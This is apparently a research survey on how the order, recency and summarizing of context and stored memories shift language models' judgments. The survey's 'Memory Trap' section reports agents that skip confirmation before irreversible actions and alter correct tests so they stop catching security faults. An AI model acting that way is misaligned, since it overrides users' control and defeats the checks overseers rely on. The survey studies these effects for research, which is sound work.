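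Liu and colleagues also changed the content of older rounds in a game about trusting a partner with money. They kept the latest two rounds and replaced the 78 before them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The prompt still showed 80 rounds, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The recovery shrank as they restored more of the real history. Some of it may have come through the recent rounds, because once players start cooperating, their latest rounds soon show cooperation too. But the first change in behavior had to come from the older rounds.

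This result shows that recent events do not cancel older ones, an important part of the accumulated-content view. It does not show that position is irrelevant, because the experiment set 78 older rounds against only two recent ones. Even if each recent round had ten times the weight of an older one, the older rounds would still have outweighed the recent ones. A fairer comparison would replace the oldest ten rounds in one condition and the latest ten in another.

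It is also not clearly a mistake for the older rounds to count. A partner's record of defection is evidence about what the partner will do next, so a player can change its choice without changing how much it values cooperation. The models' written reasoning suggests that their outlook partly changed. Words about cooperation were much rarer with long histories than with short ones, but words about distrust were about as common.

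Written reasoning made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning had the largest effect on Llama 3.3 70B, the model, given an 80-round history, cooperated in every round when it answered directly but in only 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues found that reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 less sensitive to a document's position. Reasoning may therefore reduce position effects while making a model more responsive to accumulated content.

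### Political attitudes after repetitive work

Work that has nothing to do with politics might also shift an agent's values. Alex Imas, Jeremy Nguyen and Andy Hall tested this in an experiment described in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* and excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026). They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that each was "Worker C" on a team that summarized technical documents. In half of the 3,680 sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.

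The experimenters varied three other conditions independently of the work. The manager was respectful or curt, the pay was equal or unequal, and some sessions included a threat to shut down workers who performed badly. After the task, each model rated political statements from 1 to 7. Repetitive work made the models question the legitimacy of the system more, by about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Claude was the only model that also became more favorable toward redistribution and labor unions.

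The crossed design makes it unlikely that the manager's tone or the threat caused the difference. The results on pay also count against a simple recency explanation. After finishing the work, the models learned how the credits had been shared. This news came closer to the survey than the rejected drafts did, yet it had no large effect. However, unequal pay may be a weaker influence than repeated rejection, and the experiment did not present the two in the opposite order.

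More rounds of revision also made the conversation longer, so the sessions differed in length as well as in how the manager treated the work. A control with five or six rounds of helpful feedback would separate the two effects. The survey came right after the task, so exposure and recency are confounded, as they were in the reading experiments. Some of the models' writing also showed awareness of being in a study, and a model that guesses the purpose of a story about an unfair workplace may play the mistreated worker. The experimenters accept that role-play is a fair description but argue that it could still matter in practice, particularly since a smaller follow-up suggested that models could pass the attitudes on through notes left for later sessions.

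### A moral version of the moved-block test

None of these experiments varies where a block of morally relevant material appears in a long session and then measures a moral choice. Such a test could use an agent that handles 40 requests for a company. In five of them, someone asks for an employee's private messages and the agent refuses. The other 35 are routine lookups that require no judgment, since Temkit's results suggest that unrelated judgments can have their own effect. At the end, the agent faces a new case in which protecting a customer's privacy would delay an urgent repair.

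In three versions of the session, the five privacy cases would come at the start, in the middle or at the end, with the same text each time. A fourth version would replace the cases with routine requests, to show whether the cases have any effect. A fifth would keep the five cases but have the agent hand over the messages, to check that the final choice follows the content. The whole session should stay in the context window, because a summary could change the content along with the order.

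If the accumulated-content view is right, the privacy cases should change the final choice by about the same amount in all three positions. A recency effect would make their effect largest at the end, and a U-shaped bias would make it smallest in the middle. The agent has to be close to undecided on the final case, and the test needs many runs. When choices are split about evenly, it takes roughly 1,600 runs per position to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two positions.

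Testers could vary the number of privacy cases as well as their position. If increasing the number from two to ten changed the decision much more than moving the cases from the start to the end, that would support the view that content matters more than position. If two recent cases outweighed ten early ones, the view would be wrong for that agent, even if both sets had some effect.

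## Does the first or the last argument win?

The four views imply different answers about which positions have an advantage. In the belief-adjustment model, a judge keeps correcting a running opinion, so the latest item should have the advantage when the judge has to answer after every item. Under the architectural view, items at both the beginning and the end of a prompt have an advantage. If order effects are noise from the answer format, rearranging the evidence should change little as long as the answer options stay where they are. If accumulated content is what matters, an argument should count about equally in any position.

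Some experiments in which models read evidence in sequence have found that earlier evidence has more influence (primacy), others that later evidence does (recency), and others that order has no effect. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, has shown both primacy and recency. Most of these experiments asked about facts. A few are closer to value judgments because they concern criminal guilt, whom to interview, or political attitudes.

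### One piece of evidence in four positions

The October 2026 test in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* used 768 biology questions, such as whether a drug increases the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The model read one piece of evidence and nine neutral items, then stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The evidence came first, fourth, seventh or tenth. The researchers compared the probability the model gave when the evidence came first with the average it gave across the three later positions.

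The effects were small, and their direction varied between models. Suppose each model would answer 50% when the evidence comes later. Moving the evidence to the front would raise the answer of Qwen3, an open model from 2025, to about 54% without reasoning and 51% with it, and would lower Claude Opus 5's answer to about 48%. The estimated shift for GPT-5.6 Sol is close to zero, and the margin of error allows a shift of at most about two points in either direction.

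The researchers also trained several versions of Qwen3 to state more accurate probabilities. The version that gave a number without writing any text first had the strongest primacy effect in the experiment, equivalent to a move from 50% to 56%. Another version, which reasoned before answering, leaned slightly toward later positions. All the versions started from the same network, so architecture alone did not determine the direction of the effect.

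Written reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by just under three percentage points in both the original Qwen3 and a trained version, although the change in the original is barely distinguishable from chance. In another trained version, the last position was as favorable as the first, so a tester who compared only those two would have missed the effect of order.

### Documents on both sides

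A web search on a disputed question usually returns documents that disagree. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 such questions and tested four models on them. Many are factual, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Others depend more on values, such as whether the diamond industry contributes positively to economic development in mining regions.

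The test of order used Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and three models from 2025: an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Gemini 2.5 model and Qwen3-32B. Each model read one document for "yes" and one for "no". Models kept their initial answer more often when the document that agreed with it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of keeping the answer was 3.5% higher in that order.

Repetition seems to have mattered more than order. In a separate test, every document opposed the model's initial answer. The DeepSeek model changed its answer in 67.6% of cases when the documents were independent and in 76.5% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The other three models also changed their answers more often when the documents were paraphrases.

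Naphade concludes that reasoning barely affects these answers, which seems to conflict with the biology results. But the prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had given an initial answer, so the test does not show what happens when a model reasons first. Reasoning that follows an answer may defend it more than improve it.

### Guilt ratings with and without an earlier verdict

The best evidence on conflicting arguments comes from criminal cases. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The models rated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). They always gave a rating at the end, and in half of the conditions they also gave one after the first part.

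The researchers compared the models with about 120 people from an earlier study, who included judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys. The table shows the average final ratings.

| | Innocence evidence last | Guilt evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
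| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Both models and the people showed a recency effect, and it was larger when they had already given a verdict halfway through. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency in both conditions because the cases are short but complex. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. These comparisons use raw averages, and the six cases were not spread perfectly evenly over the conditions. However, an analysis that adjusted for the case confirmed both the recency effect and its dependence on the earlier verdict.

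The earlier rating moved people's final rating toward whichever evidence came last. It raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the innocence evidence came last and by 1.27 when the guilt evidence did. GPT-5.2 was between people and GPT-4o. Its final rating barely changed when the innocence evidence came last and rose by 0.33 points when the guilt evidence did.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have anchored on their own earlier answer. Anchoring could explain the rise when the guilt evidence came first, since the first rating was presumably high. It does not explain the larger rise when the innocence evidence came first, because a low first rating should have pulled the final one down. They propose asking a neutral question halfway through instead, to separate the effect of judging guilt from the effect of responding twice.

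Changing the instructions did not reliably reduce the effect of order. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the difference between the two orders by 0.32 points, but the same instruction did not reduce it for GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the difference by 0.39 points. Both models had to answer with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning the instructions might have encouraged.

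Recency also appears in a different kind of task, where models make repeated choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), GPT and Gemini models of that period chose between options over many rounds and saw the payoffs. In two of the tasks, they followed the previous round's outcome and almost ignored earlier rounds. Two rounds after the better option had paid more, they chose it only 50–55% of the time. People took more rounds into account.

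### Whether timing works as it does in people

In people, a recency effect often depends on having to make judgments as the evidence arrives instead of only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They found that many models diverged from human behavior and that newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors.

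Both findings are in tension with the guilt ratings, where an earlier verdict increased the recency effect in models and people, and the newer model was less biased. Bessis and colleagues compared only two models from one company on six cases, so their result is weaker evidence about models in general. But it shows that the trend toward stronger bias has exceptions in at least some tasks.

Given this disagreement, someone testing an agent that notes a provisional verdict after each document cannot safely use human research to predict whether the first or the last argument will have more influence.

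### Asch's adjectives in a hiring decision

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Solomon Asch's task to job interviews, using 200 pairs of imaginary candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good traits and the same three bad ones, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad. Hämäläinen tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

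In the first experiment, the models saw both candidates and were asked to choose one to interview. GPT-4o chose the candidate whose good traits were listed first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%, which is a primacy effect. Gemini chose each equally often. Claude refused every time, pointing out that the candidates had the same traits in a different order.

In the second experiment, the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5.

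| | Higher rating with good traits first | Higher rating with bad traits first | Equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

When the ratings differed, all three models usually favored the candidate whose good traits came last, which is a recency effect. A five-point scale is coarse, so some equal ratings may hide smaller differences.

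GPT-4o's order effect therefore reversed when the task changed from choosing to rating, although the adjectives and their order stayed the same. The second experiment is closer to Asch's original, in which each group read only one description, but the models showed the opposite of the primacy effect Asch found.

The first experiment is harder to interpret because a model that sees both lists can detect that they match, as Claude did. Its choice may then reflect a rule for breaking ties more than an impression of either person. Still, a preference about who deserves an opportunity is closer to a value judgment than a belief about biology is.

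### Speaking first in a discussion

When agents discuss a question, changing the speaking order also changes what they say, because each reply responds to earlier ones. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three agents debate multiple-choice questions, mostly academic ones, for four rounds. Two agents ran on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. The researchers tested ten such pairings, using seven models that included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The group's answer was the one the majority gave in the last round.

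The researchers measured influence on questions where the two sides gave different answers when asked alone and the group settled on one of those answers. The group's final answer matched the stronger model's 79.84% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. The groups were also slightly more accurate when the stronger model spoke first (68.78%) than when it spoke last (66.43%).

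These conditions differ in more than position. The first speaker is the only agent that answers without reading anyone else's view. When the stronger model spoke last, it followed two copies of the same weaker model, and the second copy had already read the first one's answer. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who rearranged viewpoints that agents had written independently and found that later ones had more influence. Speaking first may therefore help in a live discussion, even if later viewpoints have more influence when the texts are fixed.

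Deference seems to explain part of the first speaker's advantage. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable, its influence in the last position rose by 9.55 percentage points, a little under half the gap. Telling it to be more agreeable reduced its influence by 11.07 points.

Agents rarely change an answer once they have given it, which limits how much speaking order can affect their answers later in a debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents ended with the option they started with in 92.2–96.6% of cases across six settings. Even an opponent instructed to disagree lowered the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option by only 2.5 percentage points. The first speaker can probably influence the others most before they have given an answer.

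Political debates fit this explanation in part. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues assigned Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, the roles of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tried all six speaking orders. Order significantly affected average attitudes about abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did.

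By the closing statements, the agents' attitudes tended to be the same regardless of who had spoken first. They had taken turns for ten rounds by then, so the opening statement was a small part of what they had read. The accumulated-content view predicts that the effect of speaking order would fade in this way. But the agents were playing assigned characters, and another small model, Mistral 7B, scored their attitudes, so the result is weak evidence about how argument order would affect a current model's own political judgments.

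*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a longer-lasting effect of order in a medical simulation with GPT-4o agents. The simulation varied the order in which a child with sudden psychiatric symptoms saw a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist. An agent playing the child's pediatrician read their notes and judged whether an infection was the cause. The rheumatologist, who was open to this idea, influenced the pediatrician most when the child's visit came early. Early notes also kept their influence when later evidence contradicted them, and hiding those early notes reduced the effect.

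The experiment used one fictional case with three runs per visit order, and reordering the visits also changed the evidence. A laboratory result appeared only after a specialist requested the test, so an early visit could give later doctors information they would otherwise have lacked.

### Which view fits the results

The table compares the main results. "Slight" marks effects that were small in the tests described above.

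| Task | When the model answers | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of biology evidence (factual) | At the end | Qwen3 | Slight primacy |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | Slight recency |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | No clear effect |
| One document on each side (mostly factual) | At the end | Llama 3.1 70B and three 2025 models | Slight primacy |
| Criminal cases (factual, about guilt) | At the end | GPT-4o | Recency |
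| | | GPT-5.2 | Slight recency |
| Criminal cases (factual, about guilt) | Halfway and at the end | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Stronger recency |
| Choosing between two candidates (evaluative) | After both descriptions | GPT-4o | Primacy |
| | | Gemini 1.5 Flash | No preference |
| Rating one candidate (evaluative) | After the description | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Recency, with many ties |
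| Debating exam questions (factual) | At every turn | Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | First speaker favored |
| Debating politics (political) | At every turn | Llama 3.2 | First speaker favored early, no clear effect at the close |

None of the four views predicts the whole pattern. The architectural view is the worst at predicting whether primacy or recency will occur, because GPT-4o showed primacy in one short task and recency in two others. Architecture may still contribute to each result, but the task, the training and the use of reasoning can evidently outweigh it.

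The belief-adjustment model fits the guilt ratings well, where the evidence conflicted and an earlier verdict strengthened recency. It fits the adjective ratings less well, because it predicts primacy for a single judgment of a short, simple list, but the separate ratings showed recency. Cekinmez and colleagues also found that language models diverged from people, which is another reason not to apply the human model directly.

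Answer format cannot easily explain the order effect in the guilt ratings, because the scale stayed the same while the order of the evidence changed. The ratings also hardly changed when the researchers made the models' answers less random. But the form of the question can affect whether the first or the last argument wins, since GPT-4o's order effect reversed between choosing and rating. Balancing the printed options would not have revealed this, because the two experiments asked for different kinds of answers.

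The accumulated-content view fits the size of the effects best. In the guilt study, differences between the six cases accounted for roughly seven times as much of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings as the order of each case's two parts did, and more than a hundred times as much for GPT-5.2. Order could still decide a close case.

### Permuting moral arguments

These tests don't show how the order of moral arguments affects a model's judgment. Even in the guilt ratings, the model judged whether someone had committed a crime, not whether the act was wrong. An experiment could settle this by presenting the same moral arguments in every possible order and varying when the model has to answer.

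In one dilemma, a patient with a hereditary disease asks a doctor not to tell the patient's sister. The two arguments for telling her are that she could be tested before symptoms appear and that she is planning to have children. The two arguments for silence are that the doctor promised confidentiality and that other patients may hide their conditions if doctors break such promises.

Four arguments can appear in 24 orders, with each argument in each position six times. The model would receive them in separate messages under three conditions:

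- It gives a verdict only after the last argument.
- It gives a verdict after every argument.
- It answers a neutral question after each of the first three arguments, such as how many people the argument mentions, and gives a verdict only after the last.

This makes 72 versions of each dilemma. Bessis and colleagues recommend the neutral question as a control, which would show whether any effect of timing comes from judging or merely from replying. Testers would need many dilemmas, including some on which the model is nearly undecided, and several runs of each version. They should also balance the order of any printed answer options separately from that of the arguments.

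If the belief-adjustment model is right, the last argument should gain the most weight when the language model gives a verdict after each argument, and the neutral question should not have the same effect. The last argument should also count for more after two arguments that oppose it than after one that supports it. Testers can check this because the design includes every sequence. If timing affects language models and people in opposite ways, repeated verdicts should instead favor the first argument.

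The architectural view predicts a similar pattern of weights in all three conditions, and in factual questions with arguments of the same length. If order effects are only noise from the answer format, the pattern should disappear when the model states its verdict in its own words. Researchers would test the accumulated-content view by adding versions with one argument missing. If that view is right, removing an argument should change the verdict much more than moving it from first to last.

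Running the same design on factual disputes would also show whether order effects differ between moral and factual questions. Running it on older and newer models from several companies would show whether order effects are growing.

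## Do recent memories outweigh older ones in an agent's decisions?

The models in the previous section had every argument in context when they answered. An agent that works for months can't fit its whole past into a context window, so it relies on persistent memory. Software then selects which memories go into the prompt, and a recent memory may outweigh an older one simply because the older one was left out.

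Researchers have shown that the order in which a system processes its records can change what it keeps, that agents often act on information the user has since replaced, and that one note can make an agent less careful. Whether recent memories outweigh older ones in a moral choice is still open, because most of these experiments changed the content of the memories, not their age or order.

### From a conversation to the prompt

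A typical memory system first writes an entry recording something worth keeping from a session, such as "the user dislikes being rushed". As entries pile up, it summarizes them by merging or shortening them. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the entries that look useful and inserts them into the prompt.

Order can matter at every step of storing and using memories. An agent may interpret a new remark in light of its existing notes. A system that keeps only one of several similar entries may keep the latest. Retrieval may favor entries with recent dates. The retrieved entries are then placed in the prompt one above another, so the position effects found in ordinary prompts can occur here too.

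A "recent" memory can therefore be one with a late date, one the system processed late, or one that appears near the end of the prompt. Suppose an agent has two notes about the user who wants a resignation letter. One says the user once quit a job in anger and regretted it, which favors discussing the decision first. The other says the user once stayed too long in a bad job and regretted that, which favors writing the letter. The user mentioned one in March and the other in June, but both events happened years ago, so the date of the conversation doesn't make either note more relevant.

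| More recent note | Last note in the prompt | If recent dates count more | If the last position counts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed too long | Stayed too long | Write the letter | Write the letter |
| Stayed too long | Quit in anger | Write the letter | Discuss first |
| Quit in anger | Stayed too long | Discuss first | Write the letter |
| Quit in anger | Quit in anger | Discuss first | Discuss first |

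If the software always lists notes from oldest to newest, only the cases in the top and bottom rows occur, and the two explanations predict the same choice in both.

### Processing the same records in reverse

In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of processing order alone. They kept the text and dates of a user's records fixed, built the memory once in the normal order and once in reverse, and asked the same questions each time. Their main test used 63 factual questions about 29 users, each with four to seven records.

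One of the systems, designed to expose the problem, grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. One question was about the user's experience of budgeting. With the records in their normal order, the system kept one about later financial activities. In reverse order, it kept the record that was relevant to the question, which described how much the user had enjoyed making a budget plan with friends.

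On average, the two orders had only about 6% of their surviving records in common. Answers differed between the two orders 53 percentage points more often than between repeated runs of the same order. Reversal raised accuracy by 44 points because the useful records came early in this dataset, and the system discarded them in the original order. Neither order is better in general. In a second dataset, with histories of 38 to 62 sessions and a system that kept the eight latest arrivals, reversal lowered accuracy from 21% to 8%.

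Losing the supporting records reduced accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 33 questions where reordering had displaced exactly one supporting record. The model answered 21% of them correctly without the record and 88% once it was restored. Inserting a different record in a prompt of the same length raised accuracy only to 28%.

Another experiment used a system that summarizes conversations by topic, and varied the processing order and the order of text in the prompt separately. Reversing the processing order made answers differ 6 points more often than repeated runs did. Reversing the prompt order added only 1 point, which could be chance. Accuracy changed by 7 and 4 points respectively, so prompt order may still matter. All the questions had correct answers, but a moral choice between two notes that both remain in memory might depend more on their order in the prompt.

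### Scoring memories by age

The best-known example of retrieval by age is Generative Agents, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controlled each of its 25 characters, and each character had a long record of experiences. To choose what the model would read, the software gave every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency was 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the character had last retrieved the memory. Importance was the model's rating of the event, from 1 to 10, and relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The software rescaled each term so that the lowest value among the stored memories became 0 and the highest became 1, added the three terms, and put the top-scoring memories into the prompt.

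Before rescaling, the recency term falls to about 0.89 after a day and 0.30 after ten days. Rescaling can magnify the effect of a small difference in age. If the oldest memory in the store is one day old, it gets a recency score of 0 and the newest gets 1. If the store goes back ten days, the same day-old memory gets (0.89 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.84.

Importance can easily outweigh age. In the ten-day store, if the importance ratings cover the full range from 1 to 10, one extra point of importance makes up for about 16 hours of age. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Generative Agents gives criticism and praise the same priority when they are equally recent, relevant and important, whereas people tend to dwell on criticism. It describes an exercise that gives negative memories higher importance, so an old criticism could outrank newer praise.

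Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so an old memory in regular use continues to count as recent. Programmers chose this recency rule. It determines which memories the model reads, but the model may still give more weight to the older of two retrieved memories.

Many newer systems have moved away from fixed scoring. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which the agent decides what to add, update or delete. One of them, Memory-R1, learns to make these decisions through reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to better results. Some agents skip retrieval and load a whole file of notes at the start of each session, so a note's age doesn't affect whether the model reads it.

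Other systems keep an age penalty but change its shape. Lam and colleagues give the formula

w = exp(−(t / η)^κ),

where t is the time since the last successful retrieval, η sets how long forgetting takes and κ sets the shape of the curve. With κ = 1 and η = 200 hours, it closely matches the curve in Generative Agents. With κ = 2, a memory keeps 99% of its weight after a day but only 24% after ten.

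Any penalty based on age alone fails to distinguish outdated facts from old facts that are still true. Suppose a user changes employers, and the agent learned long ago which city the new employer is in. The agent's record of where the user works is now out of date, but the equally old fact about the city is still true and useful. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, built a system that stores everything and hides a fact only when a newer one replaces it in the same role. The hidden fact becomes available again if the user asks about the past.

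The system Li and Li tested, using GPT-5.6 Luna, correctly answered 94% of 78 questions about updated facts. Accuracy fell to 60% when they left the replaced facts in view. GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, which could affect the exact figures, but a test graded by fixed rules showed a similar drop, from 74% to 51%. Much of the benefit of "recency" in these tasks seems to come from knowing which facts have been replaced.

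### How summarizing changes a memory

A memory's content can also change with age, because summarizing can alter its meaning. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 entries that two memory-writing systems had produced from long conversations. Even after a wider search for evidence, 17% of the entries from one set of conversations and 21% from the other went beyond what the earlier conversation supported.

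Such an entry often combines true details into a false statement. For example, a user may have mentioned moving to Boston and, on another day, starting a new job. The entry "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" adds a cause the user never gave. Summaries can also record a plan as something that has already happened.

Checking entries before storing them caught few of these errors. In Liu and Zhao's tests, the checking models accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported entries. Models also made most of the reference judgments, so the exact rates are uncertain.

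Repeated summarizing could make the problem worse, because older entries have usually been rewritten more times. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of dropping a qualification such as "only for this project", about 40% of entries would have lost it after ten rewrites. Lam and colleagues warn of this kind of gradual distortion, but their argument is conceptual and they did not measure how fast it happens.

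Losing detail could weaken or strengthen an old memory's influence. The memory might become too vague to affect decisions. But "The user asked me not to mention a minor test result to their mother" might be shortened to "The user wants health information kept from family", which would affect many more decisions than the original request.

An early misunderstanding can also survive later updates. *MemAgent* (2025) describes an agent that reads a very long text in pieces and updates its memory after each one. One question was about the population of the "country" that contains a fishing lake in Kansas. At the first step, the agent took "country" to mean a nation, and a passage about countries at step 617 reinforced this interpretation. At step 728 it read the population of Brown County, which was the expected answer, but still answered incorrectly.

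This fits the shift toward primacy that the belief-adjustment model predicts for a long series. One example can't confirm the prediction, but it shows that updating a memory hundreds of times does not guarantee that the latest evidence will outweigh earlier evidence.

### Outdated memories that still affect answers

When a user changes their mind, an agent should normally follow the newer memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations in which a user stated a preference and later changed, reversed or replaced it. The agent then had to make a recommendation or choice that depended on the current preference. The table shows how often two models followed the outdated preference, with the whole conversation in the prompt and with four of the seven memory systems in the study.

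| What the model read | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 56% | 16% |
| MemoryBank | 51% | 23% |
| A-Mem | 65% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 59% | 41% |
| LightMem | 70% | 49% |

All seven systems made DeepSeek more likely to follow the outdated preference than when it had the whole conversation. Four of them also made the much smaller Qwen model more likely to follow it, while the other three made it slightly less likely.

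The systems failed for different reasons. With Qwen, LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71% of cases, so the update never reached the model. A-Mem retrieved both versions 99% of the time, but the model chose correctly in only 24% of those cases. With Mem0, accuracy was 53% when only the updated preference reached the model and 26% when both did. These last two figures come from different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the gap, but they suggest that an old preference can still influence the model's choice when the updated one is present.

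When Xiang and colleagues followed DeepSeek's answers with "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on preferences that had changed fell in every setup they reported.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (August 2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues looked for the same kind of error in factual questions. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions along with all the evidence it needed, and it got 36 wrong. In 16 of those cases, or 44% of the errors but only 5% of the questions, AI judges from two companies agreed that the model had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human reviewers attributed fewer errors to this cause.

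They then wrote 234 scenarios designed to provoke such mistakes. For example, a team might use the size of a project to work out how many outside annotators it needs, and later change the size. The number of annotators then needs recalculating, and an agent that repeats the original number has fallen into the trap. With the full conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek gave the trap answer 64% of the time and the right answer 15% of the time. With a memory system that recorded which facts had replaced which, and which depended on others, it gave the trap answer 49% of the time and the right answer 36% of the time.

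Some traps catch a reader who sticks to an early commitment, but others catch one who trusts the latest mention or the most frequent value, so the 64% does not measure the strength of a primacy effect. Fan and colleagues designed their memory system around the same kinds of error as the traps, so they treat its advantage here as an upper limit. Neither study reversed the order of the old and new information, so neither can show whether the old version prevailed because it came first.

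### Notes that make an agent less careful

A memory can also affect unrelated decisions. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), an agent carried out a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it received a high-stakes task with a hidden problem that it could find by looking. The problem was a reason to check with the user before acting.

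The table shows how often each model took an irreversible action without checking in 100 everyday scenarios. The models read either nothing from the earlier session, its full transcript, or their own note.

| | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
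| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Nobody had planted these notes to mislead the agent. They had an effect partly because they left out the limits of the original request. An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. In one note, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended with "Just proceed."

Better notes would solve only part of the problem. Even notes the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Transcripts kept all the original context and still raised the rates of unsafe actions, so the agents were also overgeneralizing when they read their memories.

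Some of these changes look like changes in priorities. When the user had instead asked the agent to prioritize speed on a small chore, most notes recorded speed as a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to that chore. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary check in 51% to 72% of cases. Notes about users who had asked for kindness after a painful event also raised how often it preferred the user's own poem to a better one, from 21% to 55%.

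More memories did not always have a stronger effect. In another experiment, agents correctly updated outdated software tests over one or more sessions, then encountered a correct test that was catching a real security or safety fault. After one such session, Sonnet 4.6 responded 52% of the time by altering the test so that it no longer caught the fault. This rose to 99% after fifteen sessions. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 7% after one session to 41% after ten, then fell to 18% after fifteen. Liang and colleagues used only six series of notes for each number of sessions, so some of this variation may be chance.

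Memories of a user's private life can have similar effects on professional work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents five or six memories that suggested a trait such as impatience or thrift, then asked them to choose settings for an unrelated task. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent chose a quick check of a product catalog over a thorough one before a large merge. Across eight models, biased memories worsened important settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral ones.

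These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. To test how much this tailoring mattered, they moved the memories to different scenarios with no key words in common. 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. Even a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect, which suggests that one vivid memory may sometimes matter as much as several.

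These effects carried over into new sessions, whereas belief changes within one session can depend on text the model has just read. But the notes in *The Memory Trap* always appeared just before the task, and no experiment compared an old note with a new one of the same content. It is therefore unclear whether a permission given six months earlier would have had less influence or just as much.

### Testing memory order in a moral choice

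The table lists what each study changed. Only Xu and colleagues varied order while holding the original records fixed, and they measured factual recall.

| Study | What varied | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Processing order and, in one test, display order | Recall facts about a user |
| Li and Li | Whether replaced facts stayed in view | Answer questions about current and past facts |
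| Xiang and colleagues | The memory system | Follow a user's current preference |
| Fan and colleagues | The memory system | Use current facts |
| Liang and colleagues | Presence, form and amount of memory | Decide whether to check, give feedback, repair tests |
| Dabas and colleagues | Content of the memories | Choose settings for a task |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Moral quality and number of past deeds | Make a moral choice |

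A short search found no experiment that reorders an agent's memories before a moral choice, though one may exist. The closest is La Cava and Tagarelli's study of past deeds, which reported the effect of how many deeds were good but not the effect of which deed came last.

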